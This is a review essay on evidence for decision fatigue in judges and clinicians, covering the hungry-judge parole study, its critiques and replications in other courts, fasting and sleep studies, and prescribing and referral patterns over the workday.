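Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the original data and tested the proposed mechanism directly. According to the theory, changing a prisoner's situation takes more mental effort than leaving it alone. A judge who has just granted three requests should therefore be more drained than one who has just refused three, and less likely to grant the next.

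They described each ruling with a score:

score = leniency + β₁ × (paroles granted so far) + β₂ × (cases so far) + β₃ × (minutes so far) + facts of the case + chance

The counts restart after each break, and the judge grants the request if the score is above zero. The status-quo theory requires β₁ to be negative. But across all judges together, those who had granted more requests were more likely to grant the next one, which clearly contradicts the theory. Danziger and colleagues had already noticed this tendency and used it as evidence that judges were not filling a daily quota of favourable rulings.

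When Daljord and colleagues allowed for judges tiring in different ways, they could firmly reject the theory for only some judges.

The test also assumes that unobserved features of a case were unrelated to the judge's earlier rulings. But favourable rulings may cluster because several strong candidates arrive together, or because the judge is in a generous mood that day. Either would push β₁ upward and could hide real fatigue from granting parole. The result is therefore evidence against the status-quo theory, but does not rule it out.

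Judges could still experience a simpler kind of fatigue, in which every hearing is equally tiring, whatever its outcome. They could then become stricter as they hear more cases, even though β₁ is not negative. Daljord and colleagues accept this possibility but did not test it, because a general theory of fatigue is compatible with so many patterns.

### A judge who never gets tired

Glöckner showed that much of the pattern could arise without fatigue, hunger or bias. He simulated a judge who rules on each case on its merits but avoids starting a long case just before a break.

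His computer program generated 10,000 cases in random order and marked 36% of them as favourable, as in the real data. It gave each case a length, averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for unfavourable ones. The simulated judge worked through the cases in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case would run past the hour, she took her break and began the next session with that case.

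Nearly any case will fit when there is plenty of time left. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones are short enough to fit when five minutes remain. The table shows what happens to 100 cases that might come up with five minutes left.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Short enough to hear before the break | 4.3 | 29.4 | 13% |
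| Held over until after the break | 31.7 | 34.6 | 48% |

So a ruling in the last five minutes has about a 13% chance of being favourable. A case that the judge holds over has about a 48% chance, which makes the first ruling after the break unusually likely to be favourable. The judge never becomes stricter or more lenient, and she would have ruled the same way on every case in any other order.

The effect extends beyond the last case of a session. Some sessions end after seven cases and others after twelve, so the eighth position on the graph already includes many rulings made shortly before a break. A judge can only reach a twelfth case if most of the earlier ones were short, and short cases are mostly refusals. The later positions therefore come from sessions with unusually many refusals. The longest sessions in the mammography study posed a similar problem.

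The judge in this simulation needs only a rough idea of how long the case will take, not how she will rule. Danziger and colleagues said judges had no information about the next case, but Glöckner suggested that the thickness of the file, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer could give them a clue. A clerk who knew the case might also influence when the judge took a break.

He then removed this foresight, so that the judge stops only once a case has taken her past the time limit. The decline disappears if the analysis includes every case. It returns, at about 15 percentage points, if each ruling tends slightly to resemble the one before and the analysis leaves out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues did for their graph. The case that takes the judge past the limit is likely to be long, and so more likely than average to be favourable. Leaving out the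 ends of sessions therefore removes too many favourable rulings.

This explanation does not easily account for the near-zero rates in the original data. Daljord and colleagues redrew the graph with every position for which they had at least two rulings. The rate still fell to about zero, so leaving out the last 5% cannot have been the main reason for the drop. But a rate based on a handful of rulings can easily be zero by chance.

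The simulated judge's very low rates also depend on how much the length of cases varies. The figures of 12% and 46% come from a version in which the lengths within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes. The real standard deviation was about five. Glöckner ran a second version with more realistic lengths, in which many cases are short and a few are very long. There, the chance that a case fits into the remaining t minutes is

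1 − e^(−(t/m)^1.5)

where m is 8.2 for favourable cases and 5.8 for unfavourable ones. With five minutes left, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit. The favourable share of those would be 28%, well above 13%. Even with only seconds left, it would not fall below about 25%. Glöckner reports that both versions produce a clear decline, but with realistic lengths the planning of breaks cannot by itself bring the expected rate anywhere near zero.

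Glöckner acknowledged that his simulated sessions also began with about 45% favourable rulings instead of 65%. The high rate at the start of the day is especially hard to explain, because a judge is unlikely to hold a case over until another day. Glöckner estimated that judges planning their breaks could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much they knew about the next case. The order of cases or real fatigue might account for the rest. He could not check any of this against the real rulings, because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues the data did not allow them to share it with him.

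### Newly collected case files

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (August 2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues used further parole decisions from the same setting to study whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison. They needed something that affected the chance of parole but was unrelated to the prisoner, so they used the order of the cases.

The researchers collected 2,360 cases by hand from court files for 2005, 2006 and 2008, and kept 804 rulings on new parole requests, made on 82 days. They left out postponed cases, so a rise in postponements cannot explain a decline in the approval rate in this sample. The decline remained when they counted postponements as refusals instead.

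The effect is much smaller than in the original study. Meier and colleagues describe it once as a fall from 60% to around 30%, and elsewhere as an advantage of up to 20 percentage points for appearing early. In their main analysis, each later position lowers the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.0). At that rate, the eleventh case has a chance about 14 points lower than the first. Half of all cases came within about the first five positions of a session, so for many prisoners the order changed the chance of parole by only a few points.

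Those figures are much easier to believe. A fall from 60% to 40% corresponds to a d of 0.45, and a fall from 60% to 30% to a d of 0.69. The smaller effect is not far above that of prolonged mental work in the laboratory. Meier and colleagues suggest that the original graph may have shown a steeper drop because it left out the last 5% of cases, one of the faults Glöckner had identified.

The new data partly confirm what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said about lawyers. Of 12 characteristics Meier and colleagues checked, only the presence of a lawyer varied clearly with the order of cases. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners. After controls, having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two suggests that the difference in representation could contribute about 3 points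 to the gap between early and late cases, which is too little to explain the decline. The researchers also reweighted the data so that early and late prisoners were equally likely to have a lawyer, and analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Their estimates were in the same direction each time.

They then tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges hold long cases over until after a break, the decline should nearly vanish when the analysis leaves out the first few or last few cases of each session. The decline shrank but remained substantial when they dropped the first three or the last three cases. It also persisted when they dropped the last five minutes of every session, and when they accounted for the length of the previous case.

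They also found no sign that cases became shorter over a session, as they would if judges saved long cases for after the break, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule this out. Over ten positions, the average length could have fallen by almost three minutes or risen by more than three, while favourable and unfavourable rulings in the original study differed by only about two minutes. Breaks may therefore still contribute to the decline, although they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

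The late prisoners may still have had weaker cases in ways that the files do not show. Officials told the researchers that the prison service set the order at random and that traffic delays sometimes changed it, whereas in the earlier account the order depended on when lawyers arrived. The researchers had no transcripts of the hearings and no information about pending charges. They calculated that hidden differences between early and late prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. This calculation is useful only if the recorded differences are a good guide to the hidden ones.

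The reoffending figures offer a rare chance to test whether the late decisions were worse. With each later position in a session, a prisoner's chance of returning to prison rose by about one percentage point. If the order of cases was effectively random, the judges' decisions did get worse, because late in a session they were refusing parole to people who would have done better outside.

But we would also see the same result if riskier prisoners tended to come later. They would get parole less often and reoffend more often because they were riskier.

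The size of the estimated benefit is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Meier and colleagues estimate that, for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the order, parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points. Yet only about half of the prisoners who served their full term returned. Prisoners whose cases were close calls may have been unusually likely to benefit, and the confidence interval is wide, from about 13 points to more than 100. Still, an estimated reduction larger than the return rate among prisoners who served their full term suggests that chance or hidden differences between the prisoners have inflated the estimate.

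This is not an independent replication either. Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim worked on both studies, and the decisions come from the same parole system. The researchers also had to sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents them from sharing the data, so outsiders cannot easily check their choices about which cases to include. The new files make it likely that prisoners who appeared later in a session did have a somewhat lower chance of parole. They do not show whether hunger was the reason. Meier and colleagues list fatigue, mood and hunger as possible causes and do not try to choose between them.

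### An argument for AI in courts

The original finding spread far beyond psychology. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* the year the paper was published. By October 2021, the paper had more than 1,400 citations. According to Chatziathanasiou, writers who want courts to adopt AI often cite the hungry judge when others object that algorithms are biased.

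The dispute is largely about software such as COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics say such a program can disadvantage an ethnic group even if it ignores race, because it uses other facts that are correlated with race. The company that sells it may not disclose how it works, and judges may trust its scores too much. The economist Jennifer Doleac responded to such concerns in 2017 by pointing out that people are biased too, citing the effect of hunger on judges. Chatziathanasiou found the same argument in academic articles, policy reports and opinion pieces.

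He does not deny that human bias can be a good reason to use a decision aid, but he objects that this example makes the courts look far worse than the evidence warrants. If parole depended on how recently the judge had eaten, almost any machine would seem an improvement, and there would be little reason to examine its errors closely. He also worries that exaggerated claims about judges undermine public trust in the courts.

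Chatziathanasiou concludes from the evidence available in 2022 that there is no hungry judge effect. The critiques do not justify so strong a conclusion. Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the decline, but he explicitly allowed that fatigue could contribute, and the newer case files suggest a smaller decline that the planning of breaks does not easily explain.

His objection to the argument for AI does not depend on that conclusion. Even if a judge becomes somewhat stricter over a session, we would need to know how often a particular program makes mistakes, and for whom, before we could say that it would do better. A compulsory break, which Meier and colleagues suggest, would be a simpler remedy. A risk score usually still goes to the same judge at the end of the same session, and if tired judges prefer whatever takes the least thought, they might just follow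 the score.

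## What do other courts show?

Both Israeli studies drew on the same parole system. If judges in general become stricter the longer they work, the same pattern should appear in other courts. Researchers have looked for this pattern in American hearings on release before trial, traffic cases and asylum claims. Others have studied judges who were certainly short of food or probably short of sleep.

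### Release hearings in an American city

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2023) analysed 96,318 arraignments by 41 judges in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. An arraignment is a defendant's first court hearing after an arrest. If the case continues, the judge must decide whether to release the defendant unconditionally or impose a restriction, usually bail. Most defendants who had to post bail went to jail, because only about 7% could post it at the hearing.

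These judges sat for about four hours before their meal break, compared with about an hour for the first session in Israel. One judge normally worked from 9:00 to 17:00 and another from 17:00 to 01:00, each with a single meal break of an hour or more. If an hour of hearings can exhaust a judge, four hours should have a large effect.

The law required an arraignment within 24 hours of arrest, and courts generally heard defendants in order of arrest. People arrested late at night may differ from those arrested at noon, so that order isn't random. The share of defendants released fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9:00 and 11:00, but the proportion of serious charges and the type of defence lawyer also changed over the day.

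To correct for this, Shroff and Vamvourellis built one model of when each kind of case comes up and another of how judges rule on it. Their method combines the two so that the estimate is valid if either model is right, provided the records include everything important about the cases. After this correction, the release rate fell by about 6 percentage points between 10:00 and 13:00, and by about the same amount between 18:00 and 21:15. It stayed level in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. Judges released 58% of defendants overall, so a 6-point fall corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the smaller estimate from the newer Israeli files.

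The lunch break is a better test, because defendants heard just before and just after it had similar characteristics. The release rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before (95% confidence interval −2 to 3). If hearings had tired the judges and lunch had restored them, the rate should have risen by roughly the 6 points it had fallen during the morning. Either the long break did not refresh the judges, or the morning decline had another cause, such as unrecorded differences between defendants.

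The sample also leaves out cases that ended at the arraignment with a dismissal or a guilty plea. If those became more or less common during a session, the mix of remaining defendants would have changed, and the correction might not fully account for that.

Tired judges might also save effort by doing what the prosecutor asks. In the 39,157 hearings with a usable record of the prosecutor's request, judges did not agree with prosecutors more often as a session went on, and the rate of agreement did not clearly change after lunch. But it is doubtful that agreeing was the easy option, because judges released the defendant more than 40% of the time when prosecutors asked for bail.

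Which judge heard a case mattered more than the time of day. For cases with identical recorded characteristics, the standard deviation of release rates between judges was almost 10 percentage points.

In *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) analyzed observations of 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions. One judge decided 157 cases in 18 sessions and the other decided 127 in 16. They used a case's place in the order and the length of the session as measures of fatigue. These measures were linked to less engagement with defendants for one judge and to the amount of bail for both, but not to whether the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

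Observers at hearings can notice changes that rulings don't show, such as when a judge stops engaging with defendants. But the study covered two judges and 34 sessions, so a few unusual days could account for much of the pattern.

### Traffic court in Arkansas

The American result closest to the Israeli one comes from Pulaski County, Arkansas. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) collected traffic cases from 2019 and 2020 for *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*. Most drivers had simply paid their tickets, but 16,513 charges reached a hearing. The driver enters a plea at an arraignment, and the judge can dismiss a charge immediately. The hearings the researchers watched took about a minute each, and one judge said he could get through forty in an hour.

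The dismissal rate at arraignments fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at its end, or about 3 percentage points an hour. One sentence in the paper's conclusion gives the opposite direction, evidently by mistake. The effect size (d) is about 0.37, close to that of half an hour or more of demanding work in the laboratory. Judge Vic Fleming, who heard such cases, explained that a judge normally accepts the police officer's account at this stage. Upholding the charge is therefore the easier option, so the fall in dismissals is what decision fatigue predicts.

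Clerks set the order of the cases. The chief clerk and the lawyers on both sides told the researchers that the order was random and did not depend on the number or severity of the charges. The analysis also controlled for the type of case, the judge, the number of charges, whether the driver had a lawyer and whether the driver pleaded guilty to anything.

The study did not control for the driver's record, even though a clean one can persuade a judge to drop a minor charge. If clerks process drivers as they arrive, punctual drivers go first, and they may also be more likely to have clean records and their papers in order. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the clerks' assurance about the order of cases is weaker evidence than a randomized list.

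The 1,793 charges that went to trial showed no such decline. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that judges take more care at trial because they have more time and the stakes are higher. A driver whose charge is not dismissed at arraignment can still contest it, but one who loses at trial faces a penalty. Their explanation would fit the theory that people make an effort where it seems worthwhile. However, a trial takes one or two hours, so the difference could just as well arise because judges make fewer decisions in a session of trials.

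The fines did not change either. The researchers had expected tired judges to fall back on the statutory maximum, which drivers pay if they settle without a hearing. So even in this court, only one of the judges' two decisions changed in the predicted direction.

### Judges who had not eaten

Nobody measured hunger in the Israeli studies, but observant Muslim judges neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset during Ramadan. *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers roughly half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges.

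The length of the daily Ramadan fast varies for reasons unrelated to the defendant. The Islamic calendar moves Ramadan through the seasons. Daylight also depends on latitude, so the fast can differ by up to two hours between two Indian districts on the same date. Courts with several judges assign cases among them at random, subject to limits on workload.

Muslim judges' acquittal rate rose by 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 in India with each additional hour of fasting. Non-Muslim judges showed no such change, and neither did Muslim judges on long days outside Ramadan. In India, Muslim judges' acquittal rate was about 20 percentage points higher in Ramadan than in other months.

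The judges' greater leniency during Ramadan is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made them harsh. But a religious fast involves much more than an empty stomach. *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023) reports Mehmood's suggestion that the ritual's association with clemency might explain the result, and Pakistani judges told him that "we are too lenient" during the month. In India, the greater leniency also seemed to last for several months after Ramadan, when the judges were eating normally again, although those estimates are imprecise. The study therefore shows that hungry judges need not be harsh, but it cannot show how missing lunch alone would affect a judge.

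The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. At twenty points, it is about as large as the lower estimate of the decline in the newer Israeli files, and anyone who found the original parole result implausibly large has reason to doubt this one too.

Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and obtained the same main result. The result for Pakistan also held after several changes to the control variables, but it was no longer statistically significant when Wu allowed for possible similarities among cases decided in the same month.

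That adjustment matters because many judges share each Ramadan. If something else made acquittals more common in one year, it could affect thousands of cases at once, so those cases are not independent tests of fasting. Half a century of data contains only about fifty Ramadans. Wu still judges the finding robust overall, but it is less certain than the number of cases suggests.

### An hour less sleep

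When clocks go forward in spring, the night between Saturday and Sunday is an hour shorter. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, used this change to study sleep loss among US federal judges from 1992 to 2003. They estimated that sentences were about 5% longer on the Monday after the change than on the Mondays a week before and after. If sleep had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only 0.5% of the time.

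The legal scholar Holger Spamann reanalysed the data in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018) and found that the published figures came from a different statistical model than the one the article described. The model described gave no significant effect. A comparison without control variables also gave no significant effect, as Cho and colleagues had reported in a note.

The original analysis also did not properly account for the judge's choice of whether to imprison someone. Suppose ten offenders would normally go to prison, nine for 24 months and one for two months. If a lenient judge does not imprison the last offender, the average prison term rises from about 22 months to 24, although nobody has received a longer sentence. When Spamann accounted for this choice, the estimated effect became much smaller and was no longer significant.

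Spamann then looked at sentences from 2004 to 2016 and found no evidence that they were harsher on those Mondays. In an earlier draft, he reported that sentences in those years were shorter on average after the clock change. The new data are the most persuasive part of his case because they do not depend on which model of the old data is best.

The study gives no good reason to think that tired judges punish more. But it doesn't show that sleep is irrelevant to judging, because nobody recorded how long the judges slept, and they had Sunday night to catch up before sentencing anyone.

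A similar claim about heat also did not hold up. Heyes and Saberian reported that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in their data and code. Correcting them cut the estimate by two-thirds, and using data from 1990 to 2019 reversed its direction. Meier and colleagues nevertheless cite both original studies as evidence that judges who are tired or in a bad mood rule more harshly.

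### When one ruling affects the next

The order of cases can affect a judge's rulings even when the judge isn't tired. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied American judges who decide asylum claims. The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that a streak is due to end, as when someone expects tails after three heads. A judge who has just granted two claims may feel that a third deserving applicant in a row is unlikely.

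In the slides for their study, Chen and colleagues narrow 150,357 asylum decisions to 23,990 similar cases that followed one another on the same day, leaving out judges who nearly always ruled one way. In these cases, a judge was 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a refusal. After two grants in a row, the chance was 5.5 points lower than after two refusals.

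Fatigue should depend on how much work the judge has done, whereas this effect depends on what the judge last decided. It also does not produce a decline over the day. Suppose a judge grants 31% of claims after a refusal and 27.7% after a grant, and that the first applicant of the day has a 30% chance. The second applicant's average chance is then

0.7 × 31% + 0.3 × 27.7% ≈ 30%

and so is the twentieth's. Individual applicants gain or lose by following a particular case, but on average nobody gains by going early. Rest would not obviously help, either, because a fully alert judge can still believe that streaks must end.

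The effect was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced judges and when consecutive cases were similar or close in time. Chen and colleagues think that quotas or a wish to treat all parties fairly fit this evidence less well. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak because the previous one was strong, but that would not be fatigue either. The Israeli data showed the opposite pattern, with grants tending to follow grants.

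Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*, describe a different reason why order might matter. They suggest that judges want to be, or at least appear, consistent. A challenge to a ruling may reveal that it conflicts with earlier ones, so judges may come to favour whichever side is more likely to bring a challenge.

In asylum cases, that would plausibly be the applicant, who has a lot to lose from a refusal. In Plonsky and colleagues' asylum data, earlier applicants did fare worse than later ones. This is the reverse of the Israeli pattern, and it is hard to explain if judges find it easier to refuse as they tire. But it doesn't prove that a desire for consistency was responsible, since earlier and later applicants might differ in other ways.

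### Busy courts

A heavy caseload can change a judge's decisions even if the judge is well rested, by leaving less time for each case. Hemrajani and Hobert cite Epstein and Knight (2013), who found that busier appeal judges were more likely to choose rulings that save time. They also cite Cohen (2009), who found that judges in busier counties penalized criminal defendants.

Comparing busy counties with quiet ones can mislead, because the busy ones may also have more serious crime or different prosecutors. A sudden rise in caseload, unrelated to the kind of case under study, would be a better test, though it would show the effect of workload rather than time on task.

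Hemrajani and Hobert describe a survey of more than a thousand American judges in which long hours without a break and being unable to hear as many cases as needed were among the most severe sources of stress. The most common effects that judges reported included fatigue and trouble concentrating, but the survey did not compare those reports with the judges' rulings.

### Do the courts agree?

They do not agree even on the direction of the effect. The table includes the results whose direction is clear.

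| Court | Comparison | Change in rulings | For the defendant or applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arraignments, US city | Later in a session | Releases down 6 points before meals, level after them | Slightly worse, or no change |
| Traffic arraignments, Arkansas | Later in a session | Dismissals down about 12 points | Worse |
| Traffic trials, Arkansas | Later in a session | No clear change | No change |
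| Asylum, Plonsky and colleagues | Later in the order | More favourable rulings | Better |
| Criminal courts, Pakistan and India | Each extra hour of fasting | Acquittals up 4 and 7 points | Better |
| US federal sentencing | After the spring clock change | 5% longer sentences, not confirmed on reanalysis | No reliable change |

Only the first four rows compare earlier and later cases. The Arkansas results resemble those of the Israeli parole boards. The arraignment results do so weakly and for only half of the sessions, and the asylum data show the opposite pattern.

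Some theories of fatigue allow its effects to differ in direction between courts. Rational inattention, for example, predicts that tired judges drift toward the ruling they give most often. That fits the Arkansas arraignments, where judges uphold nearly four charges in five, and the Israeli boards, which granted about a third of requests. But the arraignment judges who decided on release freed most defendants, so fatigue should have made them release more, and they released slightly fewer. The asylum judges studied by Chen and colleagues refused most claims, yet Plonsky and colleagues found that later applicants did better. The theory therefore predicts the right direction in two of the four courts, which is no better than chance.

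Few of these studies can show whether the later or hungrier decisions were worse. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists "erroneous decisions" among the effects in both the arraignment study and the New Jersey study, but neither study checked for errors. They measured only release, bail, engagement and agreement with prosecutors.

Chen and colleagues come closer to identifying errors without needing to know the right answer in any single case. If strong and weak asylum claims arrive in no particular order, the ruling on one claim has no bearing on the merits of the next. A judge who is influenced by the previous ruling must therefore be getting some cases wrong. By one estimate, reported in Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?*, judges turned down 1.6% of claims solely because of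 this influence.

Mehmood and colleagues judged the quality of rulings by what happened afterwards. Each extra hour of fasting made a ruling about 4% less likely to be appealed and, if appealed, about 5% less likely to be reversed. Defendants whose cases ended during longer fasts were no more likely to face new criminal charges. By these measures, fasting judges decided at least as well as usual.

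Reversals are an imperfect measure, though. The paper sometimes describes these figures as covering all decisions and sometimes as covering only acquittals. If they include convictions, a judge who acquits more people will probably face fewer appeals, because an acquitted defendant has nothing to appeal. Reversals could also fall if higher courts overturn convictions more readily than acquittals. Neither decrease would mean the judge had become better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

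Arraignments allow a more direct check, which Shroff and Vamvourellis did not use. Judges in the city they studied had to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and the court eventually finds out whether each person released did return. If judges only become stricter late in a session, they should release fewer people, and a larger share of those released should return. If they become worse at judging who will return, they could release fewer people without that share rising.

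## Do clinicians prescribe and refer differently late in the day?

Clinics record far more decisions than courts, and doctors have agreed guidelines for some of them. Researchers can therefore test more often whether later decisions are worse, not just different. Some of this research grew directly out of the parole study, which made the American physician Jeffrey Linder wonder whether doctors' decisions also change over the day, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day* (2014).

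### Antibiotics and painkillers

Linder and colleagues (2014) examined 21,867 visits by adults with acute respiratory infections. HealthDay's *Docs more likely to prescribe unneeded antibiotics later in day* (2014) reported that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as the morning and the afternoon wore on. About 5% more patients received them at the end of a clinic session than at its start. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* describes the same result as a 26% increase between the first hour and the fourth. The two figures roughly agree if the 5% means percentage points and the 26% refers to odds, because a 26% increase in the odds would raise a rate of 42% to about 48%.

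Antibiotics do not work against viruses, so prescribing one for flu is a mistake at any hour. For other infections they sometimes help, so an extra prescription late in the day may be correct. Judging a prescription by the recorded diagnosis is also hard, because the same doctor writes both. A tired doctor who gives in to a patient's request for antibiotics might also record an illness that justifies them.

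Prescribing rates can differ by time of day because doctors are seeing a different mix of illnesses. In *Diagnosis-linked antibiotic prescribing in Swedish primary care*, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 42% of patients with respiratory infections during normal hours and 55% outside them. But the rates for most individual illnesses were similar at both times. They were 47% and 46% for acute bronchitis, and 10% and 9% for ordinary upper respiratory infections. Ear infections and sore throats, for which Swedish doctors usually prescribe antibiotics, made up 24% of respiratory cases during normal hours and about 42% outside them. The mix probably varies less within a single clinic session, but even a modest shift could produce a rise of 5 percentage points.

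Later studies disagree about whether the rise is general. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analysed about two million visits by soldiers to 317 doctors working for the Israeli army. Among the 95,809 visits for upper respiratory infections, doctors prescribed antibiotics at 9.7% of those at 8:00 and 8.8% of those at 16:00, with no consistent trend in between.

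Opioids are strong painkillers that can lead to addiction. Prescribing one is plausibly easier than refusing, because a patient in pain may hope for one and a doctor who refuses has to spend time explaining the alternatives. Neprash and Barnett (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, studied 678,319 American appointments with 5,603 doctors. All the patients had new pain and no recorded opioid prescription in the previous year. Doctors prescribed an opioid in 4.0% of the first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of the 19th to 21st, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients and for each doctor's usual habits. The difference corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.16.

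Other treatments for pain hardly changed. Doctors prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs in 14.3% of early appointments and 14.6% of late ones, and referred patients for physical therapy in just under 7% of both. This counts against the idea that patients seen later in the day were in more pain, although a doctor might give a patient in severe pain an opioid instead of an anti-inflammatory drug.

Exhaustion explains the timing of the rise less well, because more than a third of it had already happened by the fourth to sixth appointments, when a doctor with 15-minute slots has worked for only 45 to 90 minutes. Doctors may also prescribe more opioids because they are hurrying. When Neprash and Barnett compared appointments within the same hour of the day, doctors prescribed opioids in 4.4% of those that started less than ten minutes late and 5.2% of those that started at least an hour late. Shorter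 visits do not always mean more opioids, though, since *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* found lower rates in 15-minute visits than in longer ones for patients with acute pain who had not taken opioids before.

If the opioid prescribing rate of the first three appointments had held all day, the patients would have received 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, about 14% of the total. Neprash and Barnett could not tell how many of the extra prescriptions were inappropriate, because the records did not show how much pain the patients were in or which treatments had already failed.

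### Preventive care

It is easier to call a decision a mistake when a doctor does not order a test that the patient is due for. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) covers 19,254 women due for a mammogram and 33,468 people due for a bowel cancer test under American guidelines, all seen at 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

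Doctors ordered a mammogram for 63.7% of the women who came at 8:00, 48.7% at 11:00, 56.2% at noon and about 48% at 17:00. Orders for bowel tests fell from 36.5% at 8:00 to 23.4% at 17:00. Each decline from 8:00 to 17:00 is equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 0.35, roughly twice the opioid effect.

The rise in orders at noon, which could reflect the benefit of a break, mostly disappears after adjustment for differences among patients and doctors. Compared with 8:00, the adjusted odds ratio for a mammogram order was 0.55 at 11:00 and 0.60 at noon. For bowel tests, it fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Orders for both tests were somewhat more common again between 13:00 and 15:00, so a small recovery after lunch is still possible.

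Hsiang and colleagues also checked how many women had a mammogram within a year. The rate was 33.2% for those seen at 8:00 and 17.8% for those seen at 17:00. A doctor who doesn't bring up screening late in the day may intend to do so at the next visit, but few of the later patients caught up within the year.

Part of this gap may come from the patients. There were about 52 completed mammograms for every 100 orders at 8:00 and 37 at 17:00. Tired doctors may forget to order tests, but their tiredness does not readily explain why women attended fewer of the mammograms ordered. Women who choose a 17:00 appointment may have trouble getting away from work, which would also make it harder to attend a mammogram. Bowel tests did not show the same pattern, with about 76 completed per 100 orders at both times.

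In *Assessing decision fatigue in general practitioners' prescribing decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) studied prescribing in 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian general practitioners. They predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives), which are easy to overprescribe. They also predicted fewer prescriptions of statins, which lower cholesterol, and osteoporosis drugs, which strengthen bones, because doctors tend to underprescribe both.

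The table shows how the odds of a prescription changed for every 15 patients that the doctor had already seen.

| Drug | Prediction | Change in odds per 15 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | More | Up 8.7% |
| Opioids | More | No clear change |
| Benzodiazepines | More | Down 6.3%, but not in the confirmatory analysis |
| Statins | Fewer | Down 21.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fewer | Down 25.0% |

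Three of the five predictions held. The rise in antibiotic prescribing is very small. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 20% of patients early in the day, an 8.7% increase in the odds brings the rate to 21.4%. The declines in prescribing of statins and osteoporosis drugs are larger (d of 0.13 and 0.16).

A changing mix of visits could produce both patterns. If people come for routine check-ups in the morning and for sudden illnesses later, doctors will prescribe statins early and antibiotics late even if they treat each kind of patient the same way all day. Julia Allan, one of the researchers on the Australian study, finds this implausible for long-term drugs. Reviewing another paper in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, she wrote that there is no obvious reason why the number of patients with osteoporosis should vary over the day. However, the American opioid data suggest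 that it could, because 42.6% of patients in the first six appointments of the day had at least two chronic conditions, compared with 35.3% of those in the 13th to 21st. The Australian analysis adjusted for recorded characteristics of patients and visits, which should remove some but perhaps not all of this difference.

### Operations and referrals

The largest effect comes from orthopaedic surgeons in Sweden. Persson and colleagues (2019) studied 848 appointments in 133 shifts. *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, an interview about the study, explains that the order of patients was close to random because the hospital's scheduling should not have depended on the type of problem, its severity or the patient's personal characteristics. According to a summary by Andersson and colleagues, surgeons booked an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20%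 of the last. The odds of booking an operation fell by 10.5% with each appointment, according to Healthcare Economist.

At that rate, a fall from 40% to 20% takes about nine further appointments. The average shift in the data had only about six appointments, so a typical shift would have ended nearer 28%. That is still a substantial fall, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the decline per appointment is about 5% to 16%.

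Linköping University (2019) presented the finding as a sign that tired surgeons avoid big decisions. The finding does not show that they made worse decisions, because some patients with a sore knee do better without an operation and nobody compared the outcomes of patients seen early and late.

Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, separated the effect of time since the last break from that of time since the start of the shift, using about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call since the nurse's last break. The odds rose by an average of 49% from the end of one break to the start of the next (equivalent to a d of about 0.22).

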